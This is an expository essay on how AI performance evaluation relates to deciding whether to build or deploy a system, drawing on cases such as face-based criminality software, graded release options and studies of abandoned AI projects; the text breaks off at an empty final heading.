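# Deciding Whether to Deploy an AI System as Part of Evaluating It

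## Asking how well a system performs and asking whether to deploy it

AI evaluation means measuring how artificial intelligence systems behave so that people can decide what to do with them. Companies that build AI use it to find faults and report strengths, customers use it to see whether a product fits a job, and governments use it to look for dangers. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers in the field and defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society, in order "to inform decisions about their use".

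Deciding whether to deploy an AI system involves two questions. The performance question is how well the system does a task, or how safely it behaves, by some measure. The deployment question is whether anyone should build, release or use the system, and if so for whom and on what terms. A test can answer the performance question with a number. That number may be a large part of the evidence on deployment, but it can't settle the deployment question, which also requires someone's judgment.

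### Evaluations, benchmarks and frontier models

An evaluation gives a system tasks and scores the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks this procedure into parts. The task specifies the problem, such as answering a legal question. The test dataset holds the individual examples, which are usually separate from the developer's training data. A metric is the formula that turns outputs into a score, such as the share of correct answers. A baseline is a reference point, often the score of an older system.

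A benchmark is a standardized evaluation that tests every system on the same examples under the same conditions, so a difference in scores should reflect a difference between the systems. Two classic examples are ImageNet, which tests whether systems can recognize objects in photographs, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

The branch of AI evaluation that tests safety is known as "evals". Burden and colleagues describe its evaluators as looking more for a system's worst behaviour than for its average behaviour. In red-teaming, for example, people or programs try to provoke a system into harmful output. Such evals still measure performance, because they measure how often or how badly a system misbehaves. Carro and colleagues exclude from their framework studies that measure what happens once people use a system in real life.

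In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim points out that a score of 90% may be excellent or merely good, depending on the test and on whether the system was compared with experts or undergraduates. He also says that information has no value, in a formal sense, if it changes nobody's actions. Evaluations therefore need a framework, in company policy or in law, that specifies what firms should do with the results.

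Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. *California SB 53* (2025), which requires large AI developers to publish their safety rules, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (a hundred million billion billion), counting later rounds of training as well as the first. A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated, and the law requires a state department to review the definition every year.

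### What deployment covers

In ordinary software engineering, deploying a program means putting it into use. The term is less clear for AI, because a company can use a model heavily before any outsider sees it. Under the Californian law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for development or testing. An earlier bill from the New York State Legislature counted using a frontier model as deploying it, except for use in training, development and evaluation. The amended text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's narrower wording.

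Both laws cover internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. They require large developers to publish how they review risk assessments when they decide whether to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". The deployment question is broader than the laws' use of the word "deploy", because it includes internal use and the decision to train the model at all.

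*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged, hosted by the developer, available to other firms' software over the internet, downloadable, and fully open. This scale starts with a model that already exists, so deciding whether to have the model at all requires an earlier step. It also helps to separate public access with special limits from public access without them.

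| Deployment option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained | Nobody | Everything, since there is no model yet |
| Internal use only | The developer's staff and its own software | Can restrict it or switch it off |
| Restricted partners | Selected outside organisations | Can end access partner by partner |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone who signs up, with some uses blocked | Can tighten the blocks, ban users or withdraw the model |
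| General release | Anyone who signs up, under ordinary terms of use | Can update or withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing, for copies already in other hands |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its maker. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and reserves "fully open" for models whose training data, source code and documentation are public as well as their weights.

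The options are ordered by access, which does not quite match the order of danger. A model that only its maker can use may still do harm, so California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A model can also fall under several options at once. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes how Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, ran a website and a hosted service built on the model and also offered the model for download. In such a case the most open option is the one that counts, because the website's safeguards do not restrict someone who has the file.

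Developers can also move down the table one step at a time. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a gradual release in which the developer gives access first to a small group of users, then to a wider public, and finally releases the weights if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. The early steps give the developer time to find faults while it can still fix or withdraw every running copy.

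### Four questions inside the deployment question

"Should we deploy it?" is too large a question to answer in one go. It splits into four.

1. **Does the system work?** It has to do the job for which somebody offers it, in the place where people will use it, and not only on the test. For a frontier model this is awkward to ask, because such a model has no single job.
2. **Is it safe enough?** A test can measure how often a system fails or causes harm. "Enough" needs a standard as well, and the standard depends on the setting: an error rate that is tolerable in a film recommender is not tolerable in a dosing pump.
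3. **Is it worth having, compared with the alternatives?** The alternatives include a simpler tool, a trained person, the present arrangement, and doing without.
4. **Who is entitled to decide?** Candidates are the developer, the buyer, a regulator, a legislature and the people whom the system will affect.

Performance testing most directly shows whether a system works. It provides about half of the information needed to judge whether the system is safe, and it helps show whether the system is worth deploying only if someone has also tested the alternatives. It has no bearing on who is entitled to decide, because that right is not a property of the system. People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about who should decide. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the familiar schemes for graded release are all decisions that a developer makes about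 its own interface, and proposes that regulators administer the levels of access instead.

### Software said to predict criminality from faces

A few studies of software that labels people criminal or non-criminal from photographs of their faces show that accuracy can rise while other questions about deployment remain unresolved. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) collects the claims. One study reported 89.51% accuracy and a later one 97%. A university press release claimed 80% accuracy "with no racial bias" for software intended to help the police.

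Suppose that the scores were sound and a police force had to choose. The 89.51% came from Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who had trained their programs on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men. After an outcry, Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, worked out what a positive result would mean for a man picked at random. Their program flagged 89% of the convicted men and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. They put the crime rate in China at 0.36%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged man is an offender is

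$$\frac{0.89 \times 0.0036}{0.89 \times 0.0036 + 0.07 \times 0.9964} \approx 0.0439$$

or 4.39%. In a city of 100,000 men, the program would flag about 320 of the 360 offenders, along with nearly 7,000 men who had done nothing.

Even with a far better program, one that caught 99% of offenders and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, the figure would rise only to about 26%, so roughly three in four flagged men would still be innocent. Whether that is safe enough depends on what the police do next. A second look at a file does an innocent man little harm and an arrest does him a great deal, but the accuracy score is the same in both cases.

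The score also doesn't show whether the system is worth using, since it includes no comparison with ordinary detective work or with buying nothing. Wu and Zhang themselves declared "strong opposition against any practical uses" of their methods, and low accuracy was only one of their reasons.

European legislators have decided whether a closely related group of systems may be used, although a police chief might consider buying one an operational matter. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the conditions a system must meet for the ban to apply, and calls the threshold high because all of them must be met. Accuracy is not one of the conditions, so a system that meets them is illegal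 whether it is 60% or 99% accurate.

### Two hard cases

Performance and deployment are harder to separate when a performance result alone settles whether to deploy the system. An experiment by Bowyer and colleagues comes close to this. They took 1,721 police mugshots from one collection and 1,721 ordinary portraits from another, trained a simple program on 60% of the pictures, and tested it on the rest. It scored 95.86%. They then gave it 689 portraits from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. The program had learned to tell one photo collection from another. The study with the 97% score had the same flaw, since all its "criminal" faces came from a single set of scanned mugshots and all its "non-criminal" faces came from elsewhere.

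Bowyer and colleagues go further and argue that no program could ever identify criminals by their faces, because nothing in a face marks a person as a criminal. If they are right, nobody needs to weigh benefits or ask who is in charge, because a program that can't work has no benefit to offset the harm it causes.

Failure at the job is enough reason not to deploy a system, but success is never enough reason to deploy it, because three questions remain. A headline score may not reveal failure, however. The software's headline score suggested that it worked, and it took a second test and an inquiry into the labels to show that it didn't. Failure also counts only against using a system, and there can still be reasons to build one. Bowyer and colleagues built a "criminality" classifier themselves to show that it was worthless.

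The opposite problem arises when a system passes every test but people still object to its existence. Bowyer and colleagues mention a camera that the Chinese company Hikvision marketed in 2019 as able to tell Uyghurs, a minority in conflict with the central government, from Han Chinese. People object to what the camera is specified to do, so they would still object if it were secure and reliable and always met its specification, and greater accuracy would make it worse.

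People can raise the same kind of objection to frontier models. The assessments California requires concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A model could pass all of them, and people could still oppose it because they think it will eliminate the jobs in their profession, or that no private company should own such a model.

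Broader tests that also measure discrimination and job loss would help, but they would not turn every objection into a test that the model can pass or fail. Even with job loss measured, someone would still have to decide how much of it is acceptable in return for what benefit. And no test of the model can settle whether the people deciding have the authority to do so.

### Refusal, delay and conditional release

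A go/no-go decision is a choice, made at a fixed point, to proceed, proceed with conditions, or stop. People often confuse three outcomes that fall short of unconditional approval.

A refusal is a decision not to deploy a system, for reasons that more work on it would not remove. A delay leaves the decision open until something else is done, such as a repair or a new safeguard, and then the developer reconsiders. A conditional release allows deployment on certain terms, such as named partners only, blocked uses, or monitoring with a right to withdraw.

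A decision not to deploy a system is a delay if a better version would change it, and a rejection if no version would, however the decision is announced. Bowyer and colleagues think that no version of the face software would change the decision.

It also matters whether the decision is about one version of a model or the product as a whole. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported this as a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported it as a choice not to release. About seven weeks later the company launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter safeguards against misuse in hacking, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Both descriptions fit, since OpenAI turned down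 one version and postponed the product.

These outcomes can also turn into one another without anyone deciding that they should. A delay with no date or stated condition is in effect a refusal that nobody has had to justify. A conditional release becomes a general release if the developer drops the conditions one by one, without anyone having to ask again whether to deploy the system.

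## Why AI evaluation measures performance

Most AI evaluation consists of performance tests, which leave most of the question of whether to deploy a system unanswered. There are four main explanations for this focus. AI researchers adopted benchmarks decades ago to choose between methods, and kept them. Researchers in other traditions of evaluation have their own aims, and few of them study what happens once people use a system. Social effects are hard to infer from a model's output. Evaluators also usually start work after somebody has decided to build the system. All four explanations are partly true, but the last best explains why evaluators so seldom ask whether a system should exist.

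### Benchmarks as a way to choose between methods

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide the history of AI research into three periods, drawing partly on an account by Koch and Peterson (2024). In the first, from 1956 to 1987, rival schools pursued different theories of intelligence and had no shared tests to show which of them was making progress. Hype alternated with disappointment during these years.

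From 1987, funders, above all the American defence research agency DARPA, steered researchers towards narrow tasks with measurable results. Under what became the Common Task Framework, everyone works from the same data, the organisers withhold some test examples, and a program scores the entries. Researchers could compare how many mistakes their programs made without agreeing on what intelligence is. The third period began around 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips achieved a breakthrough on ImageNet. Performance then improved so predictably with bigger models and more data that benchmark scores became the main sign of progress.

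Benchmarks suit the job of picking the best of several entries. If $M$ is the set of systems entered and $s(m)$ is the score of system $m$, the rule is to choose

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} s(m)$$

or, in words, whichever system scores highest. Some system always comes top, because "use none of them" is not in $M$. Adding that option would take an estimate of how people manage without any of the systems, on the same scale as the scores. Benchmarks that report a human score go part of the way. But they compare people with machines only on the test questions, and leave out everything else that changes when one replaces the other.

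Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks have been effective, but object to a field using them as its only rule for selecting ideas. An idea that scores badly today may matter later if someone keeps working on it. Around 2000, support vector machines looked stronger than neural networks on benchmarks, and researchers shifted their attention to them. Neural networks later became the foundation of modern machine learning. Benchmarks also influence who takes part in the field, because groups with plenty of computing power and engineers can more easily make steady gains on shared tests. The neuroscientists and cognitive scientists who helped found NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, are now largely at the margins of such meetings.

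The part of Lotfi and colleagues' argument most relevant to deployment is their account of how the field's question has changed. Researchers used to ask whether machines could behave intelligently, and now they also ask whether machines can do so while being safe, interpretable and governable. Whether a program wins a game of chess doesn't depend on who is watching, but people have to deliberate to decide what counts as safe. Lotfi and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that benchmark scores track progress on the newer question as they did on the older one.

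This history explains well why evaluation takes the form of scores, but it doesn't explain as well why evaluators leave out the deployment question. *Position* argues about which research ideas survive, and its examples are ideas that eventually succeeded, so it can't show how many good ones were abandoned. It also cites a study of sixty language model benchmarks that shows how strong the habit of scoring is. Close to half of the benchmarks no longer separated the best models, and researchers responded by making new ones.

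### Guiding progress and certifying readiness

Defenders and critics of benchmarks often misunderstand each other. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo thinks this happens because people may use the same score to answer different questions. A team building a model needs to know whether the new version is better than the old one, while an official deciding whether to allow the model needs to know whether it is good enough.

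In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. Every model scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, but the models kept almost exactly the same order. The old scores were therefore a good guide to which model was better, but they overstated the share of new photographs that a model would recognise. The ranking also becomes unreliable if some developers train their models towards a test more than others do.

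Since 1967, people who evaluate schools and social programmes have distinguished formative evaluation, which helps to improve something during its development, from summative evaluation, which judges at the end whether it works. Koyejo points out that mistakes in the two kinds of evaluation affect different people. A team that misreads a formative result wastes a round of training, but when a summative evaluation wrongly passes a system, the harm falls on users who had no part in the measurement. A product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot first, while a regulator often has to act after the fact or demand public evidence in advance from companies that will optimise against whatever standard it sets.

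Medical devices and aircraft already have certificates of this kind. For open-ended AI systems, Koyejo says, "we mostly do not yet know how to build" one. Even a sound certificate would not settle whether the system is better than the alternatives or who has the right to decide.

### Six traditions with separate aims

Benchmarking is only one way to evaluate AI. Burden and colleagues sorted the papers they surveyed into six traditions, which they call paradigms. A few papers belong to more than one.

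| Tradition | What its evaluators mainly want to know | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Which system does best on a standard test | 72 |
| Exploratory | Whether a hypothesis about a system's behaviour is true | 18 |
| Construct-oriented | Which underlying abilities explain the scores | 15 |
| Evals | Whether and how a system can cause harm | 13 |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Whether behaviour stays within guaranteed bounds | 10 |
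| Real-world impact | What changes when people use a system | 4 |

Real-world impact studies come closest to addressing whether to deploy an AI system. They use methods from medicine and the social sciences, and often compare people who have help from a system with people who don't, which directly tests at least one alternative to it. But these studies need human participants, so they face ethical rules and practical complications, and they take so long that a newer system may be out before the results are. Burden and colleagues think these obstacles explain why the tradition is so small, and expect it to grow.

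The survey's counts are not estimates of how common each tradition is. It selected papers for variety, favoured the previous five years, and by its own account may overrepresent benchmarking. It also left out research on how people react to AI systems, which would contain some of the evidence about whether anybody wants a system. Still, it shows that evaluators have several distinct motives, which it groups as comparing systems, understanding them, and giving assurance about them. Comparison can include asking whether a system could replace or assist people, but none of the three includes asking whether people should want it to.

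According to the survey, developers of the most advanced models usually combine benchmarks with evals, and other combinations are rare. So the evaluators with the most influence over frontier releases mostly work in two traditions, one that ranks systems and one that looks for their faults. Burden and colleagues stress that finding no faults doesn't show a system is safe to deploy.

### The difficulty of measuring social effects

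Tests of capability can't by themselves ensure safety, because harm depends on who uses a system and for what (Google DeepMind, 2023). For example, a false statement from a model may do serious harm to a reader who doesn't check it and none to one who does. Weidinger (2023), a researcher at the company, proposed adding two layers to the testing of models, one for how people interact with a system and one for its effects on society. CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks* puts only 5.3% of evaluations in the human interaction layer and 9.1% in the layer for effects on society, with the other 85.6% in model capabilities.

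*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2025) looks at whether measures designed for ethical questions do any better. It collects 791 of these measures from 257 computing papers and records which part of an AI system each one assesses. About 57% assess the model and 43% its output, with some overlap. Only a quarter assess how users and outputs interact. Nearly half of the measures are about fairness, and about 90% are about fairness, transparency, privacy or trust.

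They found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. One measure, for instance, counts how often a model completes a sentence offensively. That count indicates a hazard, but it doesn't measure who read the sentences or what happened to those readers. Only 213 of the 791 measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those came with a discussion of where to set the threshold. Someone deciding whether to release a system therefore usually gets a number with no indication of how high is too high.

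The gaps are widest for harms to society as a whole. The collection includes 205 measures of what Rismani and colleagues call social system harm, but all of them concern poor information or environmental damage, and none covers cultural, economic or political harm. The review covers computing research, mostly up to August 2023, so it may have missed measures from social scientists, and later work may have filled some gaps.

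Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because evaluators and developers also neglect effects that are easy to measure. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It looked at how they covered seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously than developers did. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact.

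A company knows how much electricity it uses and what it pays its moderators, and no outsider can report either with the same authority. Developers told Reuel and colleagues in interviews that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a rule. So incentives explain the lack of reporting on energy use and working conditions better than any difficulty of measurement does. But effects such as inequality and the concentration of authority are hard to measure, and Reuel and colleagues left them out of their study because they depend on how people deploy a model.

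### Evaluation that starts after the decision to build

Even if evaluators solved all these problems and could measure a system's effects on society exactly, they would still need a system to test. By the time one exists, a company has spent money on it, assigned staff to it and perhaps promised it to customers. Most existing toolkits for responsible AI take the decision to develop a system as already made, according to the Situate AI Guidebook, a toolkit for public agencies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* treats even well-executed model evaluations as insufficient, and asks whether people who manage AI risks are intervening at the right points.

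Organisations sometimes decide against an AI system. Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why in *To Build or Not to Build?*. They distinguish non-development, a decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one. Earlier research concentrated on systems already in use. In 2024 Nari Johnson and colleagues examined 40 public cases of abandonment and described a common six-stage process, which they called campaigns to abandon an algorithm. Their study shows how outsiders push an organisation to withdraw a system that may cause harm, but it offers little on projects that end before any outsider hears of them.

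Chappidi and Singh searched academic papers, journalism, industry reports and material from campaign groups for reasons why organisations abandon AI systems. They began with 48 sources, followed references to 32 more, and added about 80 in targeted searches. They sorted the reasons into six categories and then looked for those categories in two sets of real cases.

The first set came from AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries in October 2025, 143 recorded a response such as "suspension" or "withdrawal". Chappidi and Singh discarded 52 of these because the incident didn't involve an AI system or because nobody had abandoned one. That left 91 cases from 2016 to 2025. Organisations abandoned 77 of these systems (85%) after deployment, about 5% at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot.

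The second set came from a survey of people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. Chappidi and Singh kept 28 of the 36 complete responses. These described 12 abandoned systems, 5 that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't, and 23 whose development respondents considered justified.

| Category of reasons | Examples | Incident cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
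|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, privacy, misuse, job losses | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from users, staff or people whom the system affects | 45 to 48 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection, liability, copyright | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Development problems | Unsuitable data, no way to measure the target, weak performance | 23 to 26 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | Changed priorities, no senior sponsor | 3 to 10 | 9 |
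| Resource constraints | Cost, computing power, expertise, time | 4 | 9 |

One case can fall into several categories. Ranges show where the text of *To Build or Not to Build?* and its summary table disagree. The largest gap is in organisational dynamics, with 3 cases in the text and 10 in the table. For development problems, the text lists 26 cases, 23 of which involved poor performance, and the table lists 23. The paper's appendix also gives different reasons for one survey case, so four of the survey counts could be off by one. Even with these discrepancies, ethical concerns dominate the incident cases and practical obstacles dominate the survey.

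The reasons on record depend on how cases were collected and who explained them, so they don't show that organisations ignore ethics before deployment and discover it afterwards. A database of controversies collects systems that caused public trouble, and journalists rarely learn about a project's budget or who had stopped supporting it, while people who worked on the project know about both. When Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had accused of spreading misinformation, a university spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of keeping it running.

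Both sets of cases have other limits. The 91 cases are about 4% of the database, but that share can't be used to estimate how often organisations abandon AI, since most quiet cancellations never become incidents. Chappidi and Singh recruited survey respondents through open calls on professional networks, and the respondents were more willing to report projects that went ahead than projects that stopped. Few of the 17 survey cases involve a system that resembles a frontier model. The closest is one organisation's attempt to build its own large language model to compete with the industry. The organisation stopped at the evaluation stage, partly because the model performed too poorly and partly because buying an existing tool was easier.

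Most survey respondents reported no specific process for deciding whether to go ahead, either for themselves or for their team or organisation. Some projects therefore continued despite problems that might have ended them earlier. Two teams trained or evaluated a model even though they lacked reliable examples of correct answers, which are needed to tell whether a program is right. Another team, which aimed to identify fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuses, stopped early because it couldn't find a way to measure what it wanted to predict. In one of the five cases that went ahead, a respondent had warned that a tool for extracting details from leases would produce made-up information, but the client wanted an AI solution first.

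Performance evidence does stop some projects, since at least 11 of the 12 abandoned cases in the survey involved development problems. But most of these systems failed at their job, and an organisation may try again after that kind of failure. Several respondents expected their organisations to return to the idea given more time or staff, so their cases were delays as the previous section defines them. Public abandonments can also be temporary. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. The recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software but kept the software.

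### The case for leaving the decision to others

Many evaluators would say that the present arrangement is right. They supply facts, and someone else judges. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, describes its mission as enabling "good decision-making about their development". The British government's AI safety institute says that its work informs policymaking. Both statements appear in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a blog post that attacks the arrangement. The argument for it rests on four premises:

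1. How often a system does something is a matter of fact, which trained people can measure and others can check.
2. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on values, and technical training gives nobody special authority over values.
3. People trust measurements less when those who made them also campaign for or against a release.
4. Somebody else has the authority to decide, and will use the measurements.

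If all four hold, evaluators should measure, publish and stop there.

The first premise is sound for many tests of capability but weaker for tests of values. Rebecca Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, agrees that evaluation should describe systems without prescribing what they ought to be, but she argues that benchmarks help to create what they appear to measure. When she asked Google's model LaMDA about family, its answers differed depending on whether the question contained "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Evaluators can deal with much of this by trying several wordings and publishing all the results, in which case the premise still holds.

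The second premise, that evaluators have no special authority over values, is the strongest. Running an AI company doesn't give anyone that authority either, so the premise supports keeping evaluators from deciding alone, but not leaving the decision to the developer.

The third argument is plausible, although drug regulators both assess evidence and decide on approval without losing all credibility. It also mixes principle with practical interests, because evaluators who depend on a company for access to its models have a reason to avoid verdicts whether or not giving them would be proper.

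The fourth premise is a prediction, and the evidence for it is poor. If most organisations resemble those in the survey by Chappidi and Singh, they often have no procedure for acting on the measurements they receive. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, lists the "normalization of inaction" among the threats to evaluation as a policy tool. Each time a worrying result leads to nothing, the next one is easier to ignore. A reader commenting on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* gives the best answer to this, which is that lawmakers find it easier to pass a law when the bodies that would enforce it already exist. With evaluators in place, they need only make companies' cooperation compulsory. That is a reason to have evaluators now, but it also implies that the fourth premise may not hold until such a law exists.

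A further objection applies even if all four premises are true. Before evaluators report any fact, someone has to choose which facts to collect, and that choice influences the decision. The makers of the software that labelled faces as criminal published both its high accuracy and the small chance that a flagged man was an offender. A police chief who saw only the accuracy would be far more likely to buy the software than one who saw both figures.

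Some evaluators choose their measurements with the decision in mind. In the talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, Wei (2025), a fellow at the research organisation RAND, advises colleagues to focus on capabilities that will prompt policymakers to act. This is sensible advice, but an evaluator who follows it helps determine which issues policymakers consider, and they tend to overlook effects that nobody measures.

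The objection shows that the choice of what to measure is partly a judgment about values, so the people entitled to make that judgment should have a say in it before testing starts. If a developer commissions only tests for hacking and biological weapons, job losses become much less likely to count against the release, however neutral the evaluators are. But the objection doesn't show that evaluators should make the final decision, because the second premise still stands.

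## Arguments that some AI systems should not be built

Critics who want certain AI systems never built or used mostly give one of three reasons: the system can't do what its makers claim, its method has faults that no redesign would remove, or it does harm even when it works. Most of these critics were writing about narrow tools, such as software that scores defendants or job applicants. Greater capability resolves some of their objections and makes others more serious, so the arguments don't all apply equally well to frontier models.

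### Systems that can't do their job

Policymakers, journalists and even critics of AI tend to assume that AI products work, as Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. People then debate whether a system is fair, or whether criminals might misuse it, before anyone has checked that it does anything useful. New York's transit authority, for example, carried on with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. The argument runs:

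1. If a product works, people can weigh its benefits against its costs. If it doesn't, it has only costs.
2. Many AI products on the market don't work.
3. Those products shouldn't be on the market, and nobody has to settle a harder ethical question first.

To support the second premise, Raji and colleagues searched the AIAAIC database, which then held just over 800 entries. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm, and developed a classification of failures from them.

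| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No system could do the job | Inferring criminality from a person's appearance |
| Engineering failures | Developers design or build the system badly, or leave out a safety feature | Idaho set limits on disability assistance with a formula whose makers had thrown out two-thirds of their records as faulty |
| Failures after deployment | The system meets conditions, attacks or uses that its designers didn't plan for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face searches |
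| Communication failures | The seller overstates or misdescribes what the system does | Accountants did most of the work that the company ScaleFactor credited to its software |

Better work could in principle prevent most of these failures, so they justify delay, but only impossibility justifies outright refusal. Some tasks are conceptually impossible because nothing connects the data to what the program is meant to predict, and others are practically impossible because the necessary data don't exist. Raji and colleagues put many predictive policing tools in the second group, since crime records depend on which victims came forward and where the police chose to look.

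In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) proposes "Impossible AI" as a regulatory category for systems meant to perform impossible tasks. The main examples are software that claims to detect emotion or personality, predictive policing, and software that infers gender or sexuality.

However, it is hard to prove that a task is impossible, and experts disagree about which tasks are. Some researchers regard emotion recognition as pseudoscience, while others think that better data and more inclusive development would make it work. Sharma concedes that the examples may be contentious and doesn't argue for banning all of them. Tasks that are impossible in practice can also become possible. Raji and colleagues blame several failures of medical AI on the fragmented records of American healthcare, and a developer in a country with better records might succeed.

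A regulator can avoid this dispute by requiring the seller to show that the product works. American guidelines for AI in medical devices already strongly emphasize performance. This is a good reply, but it supports barring a product only until the seller shows that it works, which is a weaker conclusion than barring it permanently. The claim of impossibility is still useful as a warning about the evidence, because the face software that had only learned to tell photo collections apart would have satisfied a regulator who required only a high score.

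### Decisions based on predictions about individuals

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to a whole method. Predictive optimization means using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome, then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. For example, a college uses predictive optimization if a program predicts each applicant's first-year grades and the college admits those with the best predictions. A college that admits everyone above a certain exam mark is instead following a rule, and one that trains a program on its admissions officers' past choices is automating their judgment.

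Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 applications that could fit the definition. They then examined eight applications that had serious consequences. One was COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. Others scored job applicants, borrowers and families suspected of mistreating their children. The researchers checked each of the eight for seven flaws.

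An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, because the decision can change the outcome. If a court sets higher bail because a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, the higher bail can make reoffending more likely. Developers also predict whatever they have data on. Optum's ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care, predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs, although people with poor access to care may need far more care than their costs suggest. The people in the training data often differ from the people the system will score. And some events are hard for anyone to predict. The health software company Epic advertised a sepsis prediction tool with a score between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but an outside study found a score of 0.63.

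The remaining flaws concern how the system affects people. Its accuracy differs between groups, and adjusting the program doesn't change the conditions that cause the difference. People need an explanation and a way to appeal if they are to contest a decision, but providing these uses up much of the saving from automation. In the Netherlands, the use of an algorithm led to false accusations of welfare fraud against 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data. People also change their behavior in response to the score. For example, a proposed formula for allocating kidneys by expected years of life would have given patients a reason to take less care of the kidneys they had.

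From these findings Wang and colleagues argue:

1. Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient, and the public has accepted them on that basis.
2. The seven flaws undermine all three claims, and they come from the method, so technical repairs won't remove them.
3. A system that exercises power over people without delivering what its makers promised is not legitimate.
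4. Everyone should therefore presume that a new system of this kind is illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws.

The evidence for the second premise is uneven. Wang and colleagues checked eight systems for seven flaws and marked all 56 judgments as supported. In their February 2023 draft, however, 34 of the 56 rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. They attribute this largely to developers' secrecy, which is plausible, but secrecy isn't evidence that a flaw is present. The premise is also true partly by definition, because they accept that developers can test decisions as interventions or use simpler models, but say each such change moves the system slightly away from predictive optimization.

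The most damaging objection to these arguments is that the alternatives are bad too. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang defend prediction as an alternative to bureaucratic rules, which are often crude, shaped by lobbying, and untested. Human judges are inconsistent, biased and expensive. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues add that some decisions require only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

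Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem that resembles the umbrella example. They say that on many tasks, a formula that a person can work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. They also suggest alternatives, such as a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. But people can game rules too, and rules can also rely on poor stand-ins for what matters. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. So their argument justifies putting the burden of proof on developers, but it justifies refusing to build a system only after comparing it with the alternatives. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which all four members of Wang's team co-wrote, returns to the gap between predicting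 and intervening.

### Harm from systems that work as intended

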